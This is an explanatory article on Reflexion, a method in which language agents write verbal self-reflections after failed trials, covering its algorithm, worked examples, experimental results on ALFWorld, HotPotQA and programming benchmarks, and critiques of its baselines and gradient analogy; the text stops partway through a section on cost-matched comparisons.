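# Reflexion and verbal self-reflection: how language agents improve without weight updates

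## Language agents, fixed weights and learning from text

Reflexion is a method for improving a language agent's performance on a task without retraining its model. A language agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose its actions. When the agent fails at the task, the model writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do differently, and the agent reads the note before trying again. Shinn, Labash and colleagues (2023) reported in *Reflexion* that agents using this method solved more household puzzles, research questions and programming problems than the same agents without the notes. Later systems keep such notes for longer and apply them to other tasks.

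### Weights and context

A language model computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, given the text it has received. It produces sentences by repeating this computation. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion weights. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text from a very large body of writing and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Developers then usually freeze the weights and run the same model for everyone.

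The context is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output, including instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents, and notes from earlier work. A prompt is the part of that text that a person or program writes to get a particular behaviour. Changing the context changes the model's output, even though its weights stay the same.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used the term in-context learning for a model picking up a task from text in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. They gave GPT-3 an instruction alone, with one solved example, or with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On the quiz dataset TriviaQA, the model answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The usual method at the time was fine-tuning, which continues training the weights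 on data for a single task and typically needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples.

Researchers have not settled whether this counts as learning. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it saw in training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, leans towards recognition and describes in-context learning as an efficient way to activate knowledge from pre-training. If that is mostly right, a written lesson can help an agent use abilities it already has, but a weak model will gain little from even a good lesson.

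The size of the context window also limits how much past text an agent can use. GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens at once, or a few pages. Windows have since grown past 100,000 tokens, but Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, points out that models recall material from the middle of a long context less reliably than material at either end. A person or program still has to choose which past text the agent rereads.

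### From model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program carries out some of its output as actions and feeds back the results. In the notation of *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the agent at step t receives an observation o_t and picks an action a_t according to a policy π(a_t | c_t), where the context c_t is the sequence of observations and actions so far.

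ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, also lets the model write thoughts. A thought doesn't change the environment or produce an observation, but it joins the context and so affects what comes next. Yao and colleagues compare it to a cook noticing between two steps that there is no salt and deciding to use soy sauce and pepper instead. One complete attempt, after which the environment resets, is called a trial, and the full record of its thoughts, actions and observations is called a trajectory.

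Yao and colleagues tested the pattern on ALFWorld, a text game in a simulated household where the agent types commands such as "go to coffeetable 1". They used a frozen Google model, PaLM-540B, with two worked examples in its context. It completed 71% of 134 unseen games with the best of six prompts, and 57% on average. With the thoughts removed from the same examples, it completed 45% at best. BUTLER, an agent trained to imitate 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task, completed 37%. The models are long out of date, so the differences between conditions are now more interesting than the scores themselves.

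Researchers dispute why ReAct worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test tasks rather than to the interleaved thoughts, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, affect the results. Yao and colleagues held the examples fixed when they removed the thoughts, so similarity cannot explain the 26-point gap by itself. But the critique is hard to dismiss as an explanation of how two examples could beat 100,000. The same doubt applies to written reflections, because an agent may do better after reading its note for reasons that have little to do with the diagnosis in it.

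### Reinforcement learning, and moving it into the prompt

Reinforcement learning is the standard way to make an agent improve by trial and error. The agent's policy, π_θ, assigns a probability to each action a in each situation c, and the weights θ determine those probabilities. After an attempt, the environment returns a reward, a number such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training algorithm then changes the weights to make the actions in rewarded attempts more probable. In the simplest version, it moves θ a small step in the direction R · ∇ log π_θ(a | c), summed over the actions taken, where R is the reward. A single attempt is poor evidence for such a step, because the reward is one number that arrives after perhaps thirty actions and doesn't show which of them decided the outcome (the credit assignment problem). The algorithm therefore has to average over many attempts to reduce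 the effect of luck. Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with a reinforcement learning system on WebShop, a simulated online store. The reinforcement learning system had trained on 1,012 human demonstrations and another 10,587 shopping instructions, and it bought a fully suitable product 28.7% of the time. ReAct, with one example in its context, did so 40.0% of the time.

Shinn and colleagues treat the policy as the model's weights plus the contents of a memory, and they change only the memory. A sentence can convey more information than a reward because it can name the action that went wrong and propose another. They acknowledge that the method depends on how well the model, or a hand-written rule, judges an attempt, and that it has no formal guarantee of success.

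*Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration* (Brooks, Walls and colleagues, 2022) had already described an agent that learned through changes to its prompt instead of the model's parameters. Policy iteration alternates between estimating how good each action is under the current policy and switching to the better actions. The agent stored all its experience in a buffer. For each possible action, it had the model predict from stored examples how the episode would continue: the next state, the reward, whether the episode would end, and which action would follow. It added up the predicted rewards, giving less weight to later ones, and chose the action with the highest total. The new experience then went into the buffer for use in later prompts, and the agent's choices improved.

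Brooks and colleagues tested their method on six toy problems. In one, the agent stands on a line of eight positions and earns a reward only by declaring the goal at the right position. Of the five models they tried, only the largest, a version of OpenAI's code model Codex, learned consistently. They describe Codex as having no prior knowledge of these problems, so the result is some evidence that a model can learn from new experience in its context as well as recall what it already knows, although they had to add hints to the prompt format for the harder problems. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) counts the method among the earliest agent designs derived from a reinforcement learning algorithm. Shinn and colleagues credit it as an inspiration for their agent's memory, but their Reflexion agent rereads an explanation of what happened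 instead of the raw records.

### Three practices that look alike

Agents that "learn from their mistakes" may be doing any of three things, and results for one provide little evidence about the others.

Revising in place means improving a single answer before handing it over. In an example from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), someone drafts an email that reads "Send me the data ASAP", sees that it is rude, and rewrites it as a polite request. Madaan and colleagues had one model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it for up to four rounds, with all earlier drafts and criticisms kept in the context. The average gain across seven tasks was about 20 percentage points, but it varied widely. With GPT-4, preference scores for dialogue responses rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while accuracy in mathematics rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. Several of the largest gains came on tasks that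 people or GPT-4 scored by preference, where a more polished text can win without being more correct. In mathematics the criticism was at fault, because for 94% of problems ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good. Gains there rose above 5% once an outside source indicated which answers were wrong. A smaller model, Vicuna-13B, often failed to improve its drafts even when the researchers supplied the feedback. That fits the view that text in the context mainly helps a model use skills it already has.

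In Reflexion, an agent that fails a task writes itself a note about what went wrong, then starts the same task again from the beginning after reading the note. Shinn and colleagues give an example from ALFWorld in which the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. In the first trial, it picked up a mug from desk 1, where a lamp also stood, then walked to desk 2 and twice tried to use the lamp from there, with no effect. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, recorded that the lamp was on desk 1, and proposed going there first. In the second trial, it went to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded. It had again picked up the mug before using the lamp, so its diagnosis was probably wrong and the useful part of the note was the lamp's location.

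That note works only because the second trial begins in the same room. If the lamp were somewhere else, the note would be useless or would even send the agent to the wrong desk.

An agent therefore needs more general notes to carry lessons to different tasks. The wardrobe builder who writes "leave every screw loose until all the panels are in" can also use that advice on a bookcase. *ExpeL* (2023) is an early system of this type. Its agent retries each training task as in Reflexion, up to a fixed number of times, and saves both failed and successful trajectories. It then draws general lessons from them for use on other tasks. Unlike an agent that only retries the same task, it needs lessons that hold beyond the cases that produced them, and it has to find the right lesson at the right moment.

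The early papers classified each other's methods by different criteria. Madaan and colleagues group Reflexion with prompted refinement methods that they mark as not iterative. Shinn and colleagues mark Self-Refine as lacking memory and describe it as limited to tasks with a single output. Each comparison is reasonable by its own criteria, but a reader who assumes the two methods compete at the same task will misread both sets of results.

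### Reflexion among its neighbours

A few weeks after Reflexion, written reflection appeared in a rather different system. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) filled a simulated town with 25 characters, each run by ChatGPT. Each character has a memory stream, a running list in plain language of everything it observes. The whole list would not fit in the context, so the program scores every entry for recency, importance and relevance to the current situation, and shows the model the entries with the highest totals. The model rates each entry's importance from 1 to 10 when the entry is made.

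A character reflects when the importance scores of its recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per simulated day. The model reads the 100 latest entries in the character's memory stream, proposes three questions they could answer, retrieves memories relevant to each question, and writes conclusions that cite the supporting entries. These conclusions go back into the memory stream, where later reflections can build on them. In an example from Park and colleagues, the model had to pick which acquaintance Klaus Mueller, a student, would choose to spend an hour with. From raw observations alone, it picked Wolfgang, the dormitory neighbour Klaus passes most often. When it also had reflections about Klaus's devotion to research and about an interest he shares with Maria, it picked Maria.

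Park and colleagues gave the characters in their simulated town no repeated trials or success signal, and judged them by how believable they were. A reflection in Reflexion is narrower than one in the town, because it covers why an attempt went as it did and what to do differently. Du's survey reasonably places the two systems side by side as steps in the history of agent memory. However, it also credits the town with months of coherent social behaviour, while Park and colleagues' end-to-end test covered two days of game time.

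*Reflexion* first went online on 20 March 2023 and was revised on 21 May, 10 June and 10 October. Madaan and colleagues cite the early version, by Noah Shinn, Beck Labash and Ashwin Gopinath, with the subtitle "an autonomous agent with dynamic memory and self-reflection". The subtitle later became "Language Agents with Verbal Reinforcement Learning", and the list of authors changed too. The version in the proceedings of NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference, is by Shinn, Federico Cassano, Gopinath, Karthik Narasimhan and Shunyu Yao (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023). Narasimhan and Yao had both worked on ReAct. Labash is not on the conference list but is one of six authors on another version with the new subtitle.

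The later subtitle has probably caused some confusion. Shinn and colleagues call the written feedback a "semantic" gradient signal because it gives the agent a direction for improvement. But Reflexion doesn't compute a gradient, and a failed trial changes only the text that the model will read next time.

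## The Reflexion loop, step by step

A Reflexion agent's weights are fixed, so everything it learns between attempts has to fit into a few sentences of text. Shinn and colleagues divide writing and using that text among three components. The actor, M_a, is the language model that attempts the task. The evaluator, M_e, judges the attempt and can be another model, a hand-written rule or an answer key. The self-reflection model, M_sr, is a language model that writes a note after a failure. One model can fill all three roles if it gets a different prompt for each. The notes go into a memory, mem, which starts empty.

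### The algorithm

A run on one task goes as follows, with t counting the trials from 0.

1. The actor attempts the task. Its actions a and the observations o that come back form the trajectory τ_t = [a_0, o_0, …, a_i, o_i].
2. The evaluator scores the trajectory: r_t = M_e(τ_t). For household tasks and questions, the score is just success or failure.
3. If the attempt succeeded, or the agent has used up its trials, the run ends.
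4. Otherwise the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the notes already in memory, and writes a new note: sr_t = M_sr(τ_t, r_t, mem).
5. The surrounding program appends sr_t to mem. If mem then holds more than Ω notes, the program drops the oldest. Ω is usually between 1 and 3, so that the notes fit in the context.
6. The program resets the environment, and the actor starts trial t + 1 with mem in its context.

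The published pseudocode has an error in its stopping rule. It repeats the loop while the evaluator has not passed the attempt "or" the trial count t is below the maximum. Under that rule, the agent would continue after a success until its trials ran out, and would never stop trying a task it couldn't solve. The prose description ends the run once the evaluator accepts an attempt, so the intended word must be "and".

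The trajectory serves as short-term memory, which the actor loses at the reset, and the notes serve as long-term memory. The self-reflection model, M_sr, receives the whole record of the failed attempt, while the actor in the next trial usually has only the note and can't use any details it omits.

For household tasks, M_sr receives a prompt saying that its attempt failed, with instructions to think about its strategy instead of summarising the environment and to write a short new plan that names specific actions. The prompt also includes two worked examples, each pairing a failed trajectory with an ideal reflection.

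### The mug and the desk lamp

The earlier example of the mug and the desk lamp illustrates the loop. The room contains a bed, two desks, six drawers, six shelves and a few other things. To succeed, the agent has to hold the mug and switch on the lamp.

In the first trial, mem is empty. The actor plans to find and take a mug, then find and use a desk lamp. It tries two drawers and goes to desk 1, where the observation lists both a mug and a desk lamp. It takes the mug, then writes that it should start looking for a lamp at desk 1, where it already is. The game returns "Nothing happens." The actor goes to desk 2, which holds an alarm clock, a bowl, another mug and two pencils. It writes that it has found a desk lamp and twice gives the command to use it. Neither command has any effect, and the trial fails.

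The plan was sound, but the agent went wrong because it overlooked the lamp on desk 1 and then treated desk 2 as if it had one.

M_sr's note blames the order of the plan instead, and adds that the lamp is on desk 1.

In the second trial, the agent goes straight to desk 1. Once there, the actor still writes out its old plan, with the mug first and the lamp second, and succeeds with it after three actions. The March 2023 version of *Reflexion* reports that an agent that retried without notes needed six trials for this task.

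The fact about the room was useful. The advice about order addressed a fault that hadn't caused the failure, and the agent ignored that advice anyway.

The wrong diagnosis probably comes from one of the two worked examples in the reflection prompt, which the March 2023 version prints in full. In that example, the task is to look at a bowl under a desk lamp. The room has the same furniture, and the lamp is also on desk 1. The example's ideal reflection is nearly identical to the note about the mug, with "bowl" in place of "mug". The diagnosis doesn't fit the example either, because the agent there found the lamp before the bowl and failed only because it never carried the bowl back to the lamp.

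So M_sr probably copied the diagnosis from the example rather than working it out from the trajectory. It may have copied the lamp's location too. The location was correct in both rooms, so we can't tell from this case whether the model got it from the failed trial's record or from the prompt.

The agent did worse on the same kind of task in another run. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, re-examined public logs of Reflexion runs in which GPT-3.5 played 134 ALFWorld games. In one game, the agent again had to examine a mug with a desk lamp, and it took 13 trials. In the first three, it followed a search route for a different room and tried to use an object without first walking to it.

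### How the parts were filled in

The three kinds of task in the 2023 experiments needed quite different evaluators.

ALFWorld reports when the agent has completed a task but never declares a failure, so an agent that is stuck could go on indefinitely. Shinn and colleagues added a rule that can be written as a function h of the trajectory so far:

h = 1 if the agent has repeated the same action and received the same response for more than 3 cycles, or has taken more than 30 actions; otherwise h = 0.

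When h = 1, the program stops the trial, asks for a reflection and resets the room. The mug trial ends after only two identical commands, so the published record is probably abridged or comes from a stricter setting. Alternatively, a language model judges whether the agent has failed. The agent keeps its last three reflections. The comparison runs used the same rule to reset the room but skipped the reflection, which separates the effect of the reflections from the effect of extra attempts.

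A trial can reach the limit of 30 actions even when the agent has made no mistake, because the room has too many cupboards to search. Shinn and colleagues name two situations in which the notes help: when a thorough search has to be spread over several trials like this, and when an early error spoils a long trajectory. In the first, the notes mainly record what is where in the room, which is a more modest achievement than diagnosing a mistake.

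For question answering, the experiments used HotPotQA, a set of questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles. Some agents searched Wikipedia themselves, and others received the relevant text and only had to reason about it. The evaluator accepted an answer only if it exactly matched the true one. This check relies on an oracle label, which an agent in ordinary use would rarely have. Shinn, Labash and Gopinath had also tried comparing meanings instead of wording, but this method accepted some wrong answers and rejected some correct ones, and a person had to sort out the errors. The agent stored three reflections and abandoned a question after three failures in a row.

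One question was which role in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!* an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* was best known for. In the first trial, the agent retrieved the film's cast, which included Sam Kelly. It then looked up Gorden Kaye, who was not in the cast, and gave his role as its answer. The published reflection recommends searching for Gorden Kaye, the step that had just led to the wrong answer. In the second trial, the agent looked up Sam Kelly instead and answered correctly. As with the mug, success on the next attempt doesn't show that the reflection was right.

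In programming, the agent had to write the body of a function from its description, such as one that finds the smallest sum of any unbroken stretch of a list of numbers. The agent also wrote its own varied set of tests, each pairing an input with the expected output, such as the list [2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 4] with 1. A program discarded any test that was not valid code and sampled up to six of the rest. If the function passed them all, the agent submitted it. If not, M_sr wrote a reflection, and the actor tried again.

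The agent never saw the benchmark's hidden tests, so its submission could count as a first attempt. However, its score depended on how good its own tests were.

The programming agent stored only one reflection, but its actor also reread its previous code and the test results. It could therefore patch a nearly correct function, whereas the household agent had to restart its task from the beginning. This makes the programming version closer to revising an existing attempt. It also makes the reflection's contribution harder to isolate, because a failed test already gives the actor something specific to fix.

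### The policy as weights plus memory

Shinn and colleagues write the agent's policy as π_θ(a_i | s_i), the probability of action a_i in situation s_i, where θ = {M_a, mem} includes both the model and its memory. Because θ normally stands for the weights alone, the formula looks as if training had taken place.

The notation in *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, keeps the two apart:

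a ~ π_θ(a | I, o, m)

Here θ is the fixed weights, I is the fixed instructions, o is what the agent observes and m is what it has retrieved from memory. The symbol ~ means that the agent draws its action at random according to these probabilities. To apply this to Reflexion, let o include the trajectory so far and let m_t be all the notes in memory during trial t. After a failed trial, the two parts of the policy change as follows:

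- θ stays the same.
- m_{t+1} = the most recent Ω notes among those in m_t and the new note sr_t.

The probabilities π_θ(a | I, o, m_{t+1}) can therefore differ from π_θ(a | I, o, m_t) even when the observation is the same. Both trials with the mug began with the same description of the room, but the agent went to drawer 1 when it had no notes and to desk 1 when it had a note about that desk. A single draw from each distribution can't prove that the probabilities changed, but the note is the obvious explanation for the different action.

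The claim that memory is part of the policy is trivial in one sense, because any change to a model's context can change what it does. Adding a note about the weather would also give the agent a new policy. Calling the update "reinforcement" implies that the new policy tends to be better, which doesn't follow from the formula.

Because the agent's lessons are stored as notes, deleting them restores the original agent exactly, which is hard to do after retraining unless someone has kept the old weights. People can also read the notes to see what the agent has learned. Shinn and colleagues suggest monitoring reflections to check an agent's intentions before it uses a tool. That would work only to the extent that the notes describe what drives the agent's behaviour, and in the mug example half of the note had no visible effect on what the agent did.

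Later researchers have kept the idea and worked on the memory. *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026) defines an agent's state as the pair ⟨θ, M_t⟩, where only the memory M_t changes. Du gives one equation for choosing an action and another for updating the memory, and argues that a good update should summarise, remove duplicates, resolve contradictions and sometimes delete. Reflexion's update only appends the new note and discards the oldest ones, whether or not they were useful.

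Du also warns that one bad entry can affect many later steps. With a limit of three notes, a false note drops out after three more failures, but M_sr reads the existing notes when it writes a new one, so it can copy the error forward before then. In one game that Dixit and colleagues examined, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the game restated the correct task at the start of every trial.

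### How far the gradient comparison holds

A gradient measures how much a quantity, such as the expected reward, would change if each weight moved slightly. Training then applies the update θ′ = θ + α·g, where g is the gradient and α is the step size. If g is exact and not zero, a small enough step will raise the expected reward. In practice the algorithm can only estimate g, so it averages over many attempts.

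Shinn and colleagues describe a reflection as a "semantic" gradient, and it also points towards an improvement. In their account, M_sr can infer that action a_i led to the mistaken actions a_{i+1} and a_{i+2}, and can name another action, a_i′, that would have avoided them. Such a reflection directly addresses the credit assignment problem.

Theoretical work supports the value of such sentences. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that must find a hidden sequence of L correct steps, with k options for each step. If the feedback reveals only whether the whole sequence is right, the difficulty grows as k^L. If it identifies the first wrong step, the difficulty grows as k·L, and if it also supplies the correction, as L. With ten options for each of five steps, k^L is 100,000, k·L is 50 and L is 5.

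These savings depend on where the feedback comes from. Xu and colleagues assume that the environment supplies it and that it is unbiased, meaning that on average it fits the truth at least as well as any alternative. They also assume that the learner can check whether a hypothesis is consistent with the feedback. In Reflexion, the evaluator mostly supplies the least informative kind of feedback, a success or failure signal, and the agent writes the explanation itself. M_sr can draw on the trajectory, which contains clues such as "Nothing happens", and on the model's general knowledge. It can't add information about the environment beyond what these contain. Its diagnosis of the faulty step is a guess, though it may be a good one.

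A training algorithm calculates the gradient g from the rewards and the policy's own probabilities. The biggest difference in Reflexion is that nothing measures whether following a note would make success more likely. The note also has no step size like α to control how much it changes the agent's behavior, so one extra sentence might change a single action or send the agent on an entirely different search.

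Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether criticism works like a gradient in a related method, in which a model criticises its answers to training questions and then rewrites its own general instructions. If it did, training on wrong answers should have made the model worse. But when they replaced the correct answers with false ones, accuracy did not drop significantly on any of three datasets. They also ran the method for 100 steps on only 30 questions. A model trained with gradients would normally begin to memorise so few questions, but accuracy on them stayed about where it had been after the first 10 steps.

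Their explanation is that the criticism mostly produces general advice, such as reasoning step by step, and uses little from any particular question. One of the best prompts falsely told the model that a type of logic puzzle always has a definite answer, which raised accuracy because the model had been answering "unknown" far too often.

The experiments used one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and could have missed small effects. Their results apply only partly to Reflexion, because a Reflexion agent retries the same task and can use a specific fact, such as the location of a lamp. The finding that written feedback can help even when its reasoning is wrong does apply.

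A note doesn't guarantee improvement either. Dixit and colleagues looked at the 50 games in which the agent had written at least one reflection. In 16 of them, at least half of the reflections after the first were near-copies of earlier ones, and none of the 121 reflections in those games named the right object. When they reran the 16 games with the memory wiped before every trial, the agent solved two on the first attempt that had taken it seven and eight trials with its notes.

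Two games are a small sample, and the other 14 are hard to interpret because the paper gives conflicting results for them. The agent solved none of the 14 within ten trials without notes. For the runs with notes, the paper lists solutions within ten trials for ten of these games, but it also reports that none was solved in that time. The logs are good evidence that an agent can get stuck on a false note, but they don't show how often it would do better without notes.

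Like gradient methods, Reflexion can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse although a very different approach would do better. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of WebShop, a simulated store, where they stopped after four trials because the agent was hardly improving and its reflections weren't helpful. In the March 2023 version of their paper, they blame much of this on the store's search engine, while in the later version they conclude that Reflexion can't solve tasks that require a lot of varied exploration. The later explanation seems more accurate. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually keep some randomness in the agent's choices so that it tries new things, whereas a reflection tends to commit the agent to one specific plan.

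Some later systems offer a narrow guarantee. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent with fixed weights that stores reusable skills (instructions and code) and rewrites them after failures. It relies on a theorem that, under certain conditions, the agent's method of choosing which stored item to read converges to the best possible one. The theorem doesn't establish that what the agent has written is correct, so the system tests each rewritten skill and restores the old version if the new one fails. Reflexion has no such check, and it keeps a note until newer ones replace it, even if the next trial went worse.

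## What the original experiments found

To measure how often reflections help, Shinn and colleagues ran agents with and without them on sets of household tasks, questions and programming problems. They used OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### Household tasks

The household experiment used the same 134 ALFWorld games that Yao and colleagues had tested ReAct on. A ReAct agent ran on GPT-3 with two worked examples in its context. With reflections, it completed 130 of the games within 12 trials.

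The comparison agent, which retried without reflections, stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials and finished about 22 percentage points lower, with roughly 100 games solved. In the code released with *Reflexion*, this baseline is the same program with its memory switched off. Extra attempts alone therefore can't explain the gap, which makes this the most convincing result of the original experiments.

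In failed games, the agent often acted as if it were holding an object it had never picked up. It would then take a long series of actions that depended on having the object, and couldn't trace the failure to its cause. Reflections removed almost all of these cases. Without reflections, the rate of errors that Shinn and colleagues class as hallucinations levelled off at 22%.

### Questions about Wikipedia

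For question answering, the researchers tested three kinds of agent on a random sample of 100 HotPotQA questions, so one percentage point is one question. The first agent received the relevant Wikipedia text and reasoned step by step to an answer, a method known as chain of thought. The second reasoned the same way without the text, and the third was a ReAct agent that searched Wikipedia itself. The table leaves out the second agent because the researchers did not break down its scores by model.

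| Agent | Model | Correct without reflection | Correct with reflection | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given the text | text-davinci-003 | 60 | 77 | 17 of 40 |
| Given the text | GPT-3.5-turbo | 57 | 71 | 14 of 43 |
| Given the text | GPT-4 | 68 | 80 | 12 of 32 |
| Has to search | text-davinci-003 | 30 | 55 | 25 of 70 |
| Has to search | GPT-3.5-turbo | 26 | 38 | 12 of 74 |
| Has to search | GPT-4 | 39 | 51 | 12 of 61 |

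In one question, the agent had to name the series of battles for control of New York City and New Jersey that included fighting near White Plains on 28 October 1776. It first named the Battle of White Plains, which is a single battle. On its second attempt, it correctly named the New York and New Jersey campaign.

Shinn and colleagues put the overall gain at 20 points, but none of the six rows shows that figure. The largest gains were for text-davinci-003, the oldest of the three models. With reflection, GPT-4 answered 12 more questions correctly, whether it received the text or had to search for it. Reflection made less difference than having the right text. The GPT-4 agent that searched and reflected answered 51 questions correctly, fewer than any of the agents that received the text and didn't reflect.

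An agent might improve just by seeing its previous attempt, without any written diagnosis. To check this, the researchers gave one version of the text-supplied agent its most recent trajectory, and another version both the trajectory and a reflection. The reflection added 8 points to the gain from rereading. The researchers report a total gain of 14 points for this kind of agent, so if both figures come from the same run, rereading accounts for the other 6.

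The agents without reflections could also retry the questions they had missed. They ran at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the model's choice of words partly random, yet they got none of those questions right. That result is odd, and later experiments contradict it.

### Programming

The programming experiments used three collections of problems. HumanEval problems require writing a short Python function that matches a description, and MBPP is a similar set of basic Python problems. A translation program converted parts of both into Rust, a stricter language whose compiler gives detailed error messages. The Rust version of HumanEval contained only the 50 hardest problems. Leetcode Hard, which Shinn and colleagues assembled, has 40 difficult problems from a programming practice website, all published after GPT-4's training data ended.

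The score is pass@1, the share of problems where the agent's first submitted program passes the benchmark's hidden tests. A Reflexion agent can write and discard several versions before it submits one.

| Benchmark | GPT-4, one attempt | Reflexion with GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | +10.9 points (17 or 18 of 161 problems) |
| HumanEval, Rust | 60.0% | 68.0% | +8.0 points (from 30 to 34 of 50) |
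| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | −3.0 points |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | +4.5 points |
| Leetcode Hard, Python | 7.5% | 15.0% | +7.5 points (from 3 to 6 of 40) |

On MBPP in Python, the agent did worse than the plain model. Shinn and colleagues attribute this to the tests the agent wrote for itself, which faulty code too often passed.

The doubled score on Leetcode Hard reflects a gain of only three problems, which could be due to chance. If Reflexion solved everything the plain model had solved plus three more, and each of those three changes was equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. The HumanEval gain in Python is too large to dismiss like this, and it became the result that people quote.

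*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) wrongly compares the 91% with a baseline of 67%, which more than doubles the apparent improvement. The 67% is probably the score OpenAI reported for GPT-4 at launch, measured with a different prompt.

The researchers used the 50 Rust problems to find out which part of the agent was responsible for its gain.

| Agent writes and runs tests | Agent writes reflections | Problems solved |
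|---|---|---|
| No | No | 30 of 50 (0.60) |
| No | Yes | 26 of 50 (0.52) |
| Yes | No | 30 of 50 (0.60) |
| Yes | Yes | 34 of 50 (0.68) |

Reflection without tests made the agent's results worse. The agent couldn't tell whether its program already worked, so it had to keep editing until its attempts ran out, and it damaged correct code. Using tests without reflection didn't improve results, because the agent's next version didn't fix the errors that the tests and the compiler caught. Shinn and colleagues conclude that an agent needs an explanation in words to fix its code after a failed test.

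That is a reasonable reading, but each step in the table is a difference of four problems. Even if all four changed in the same direction, that would happen by chance one time in eight. The ablation also covers only one language and one model.

### Where reflection made no difference

The researchers tested the agents on 100 shopping requests in WebShop and stopped after four trials, when the agent with reflections had not significantly outperformed the one without them. They suggest that ALFWorld is easier to explore than WebShop because its observations show the agent what it can do next, and that Wikipedia searches need less precise wording than product searches.

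Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023) got much the same result in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models*, which tested GPT-3.5 agents on 50 WebShop requests. A single ReAct attempt succeeded on 28% of requests, the best of 30 ReAct attempts on 32%, and Reflexion with 30 attempts on 35%. Reflexion's advantage over retrying was therefore only one or two requests. They found that the reflections were often generic and that the agent tended to get stuck.

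The other null result came from a weaker model, starchat-beta, an open model for programming. Shinn and colleagues tested it on HumanEval in Python over eight runs, and it solved an average of 26% of the problems both with and without Reflexion. The standard deviation across runs was less than half a percentage point, so even a gain of two points would have stood out. This result is more precise than the Rust and Leetcode gains, which rest on a handful of problems.

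The researchers infer that the ability to self-correct emerges only in stronger models. One model, starchat-beta, is weak evidence for that, and their HotPotQA table shows the oldest model gaining most. It is also unclear whether starchat-beta's reflections were useless or whether it seldom wrote any. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, found that a model with 1.5 billion weights judged its answer correct on all 300 mathematics questions. It therefore never reflected, and an average score wouldn't show that its Reflexion loop had made only one attempt at each question.

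### How much of a gain is simply more attempts

A language model that fails a task may succeed the next time for no better reason than luck. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent has a 25% chance of completing a game on each independent attempt, its chance of completing the game at least once is 58% in three attempts, 82% in six and 97% in twelve. The Reflexion agent completed 97% of its ALFWorld games in twelve trials. An agent that learned nothing between trials could have matched that result if it had a 25% chance on every attempt at every game.

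The comparison agent levelled off at about 75%, so the games weren't like that. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, use a more realistic model in which each problem i has its own probability of success, p_i. The expected share of problems solved is then the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k over all problems.

The benefit of repeated attempts can depend heavily on how the chance of success varies between tasks. If 70 of 100 tasks have a 60% chance of success per attempt and the other 30 have none, one attempt solves 42 tasks on average, three solve about 66, and twelve solve about 70, after which more attempts don't help. If all 100 tasks had a 42% chance, one attempt would also solve 42 on average, but three would solve about 80 and twelve would solve nearly all of them.

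In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a ReAct agent answered 32% of HotPotQA questions correctly in one attempt, 38% with up to 50 attempts and 42% with up to 250. Reflexion reached 51%. No realistic number of plain retries would have closed that gap, so something in the reflections, or in the way they changed the agent's searches, improved its accuracy.

Since the formula can't say in advance what retries will achieve, an experiment needs a comparison agent that actually retries. The original experiments differ on this:

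- In ALFWorld and WebShop, the comparison agent retried without reflections.
- In HotPotQA it also retried, but recovered nothing.
- In the Rust ablation, the agent with tests and no reflections could revise its program after a failed test.
- In the main programming table, the comparison was a single attempt by GPT-4. This includes the famous 91%.

In the HotPotQA control, the GPT-4 agent that searched Wikipedia missed 61 questions and recovered none of them on retries, which is hard to accept at face value. If each retry had even a 5% chance of success on each question, the probability of recovering none would have been about 4% after one retry (0.95^61) and 0.2% after two. Either the agent was extraordinarily consistent in its mistakes or something about the setup kept the retries from succeeding.

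### The 91% at equal cost

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, supplied the comparison that was missing for HumanEval. They ran the published Reflexion code on all 164 problems, five times, and recorded what each run cost in fees to OpenAI. They compared it with GPT-4 on its own and with two very simple agents:

- The retry agent asks GPT-4 for a program and runs it on the example tests in the problem description. If the program fails, the agent asks again in exactly the same way, up to five attempts in all.
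- The warming agent does the same but raises the temperature from 0 to 0.3 and then 0.5, so that later attempts differ more from earlier ones.

Neither agent gives the model an explanation of what went wrong. Because HumanEval might have been in the training data of newer models, the researchers repeated the test with an older version of GPT-4.

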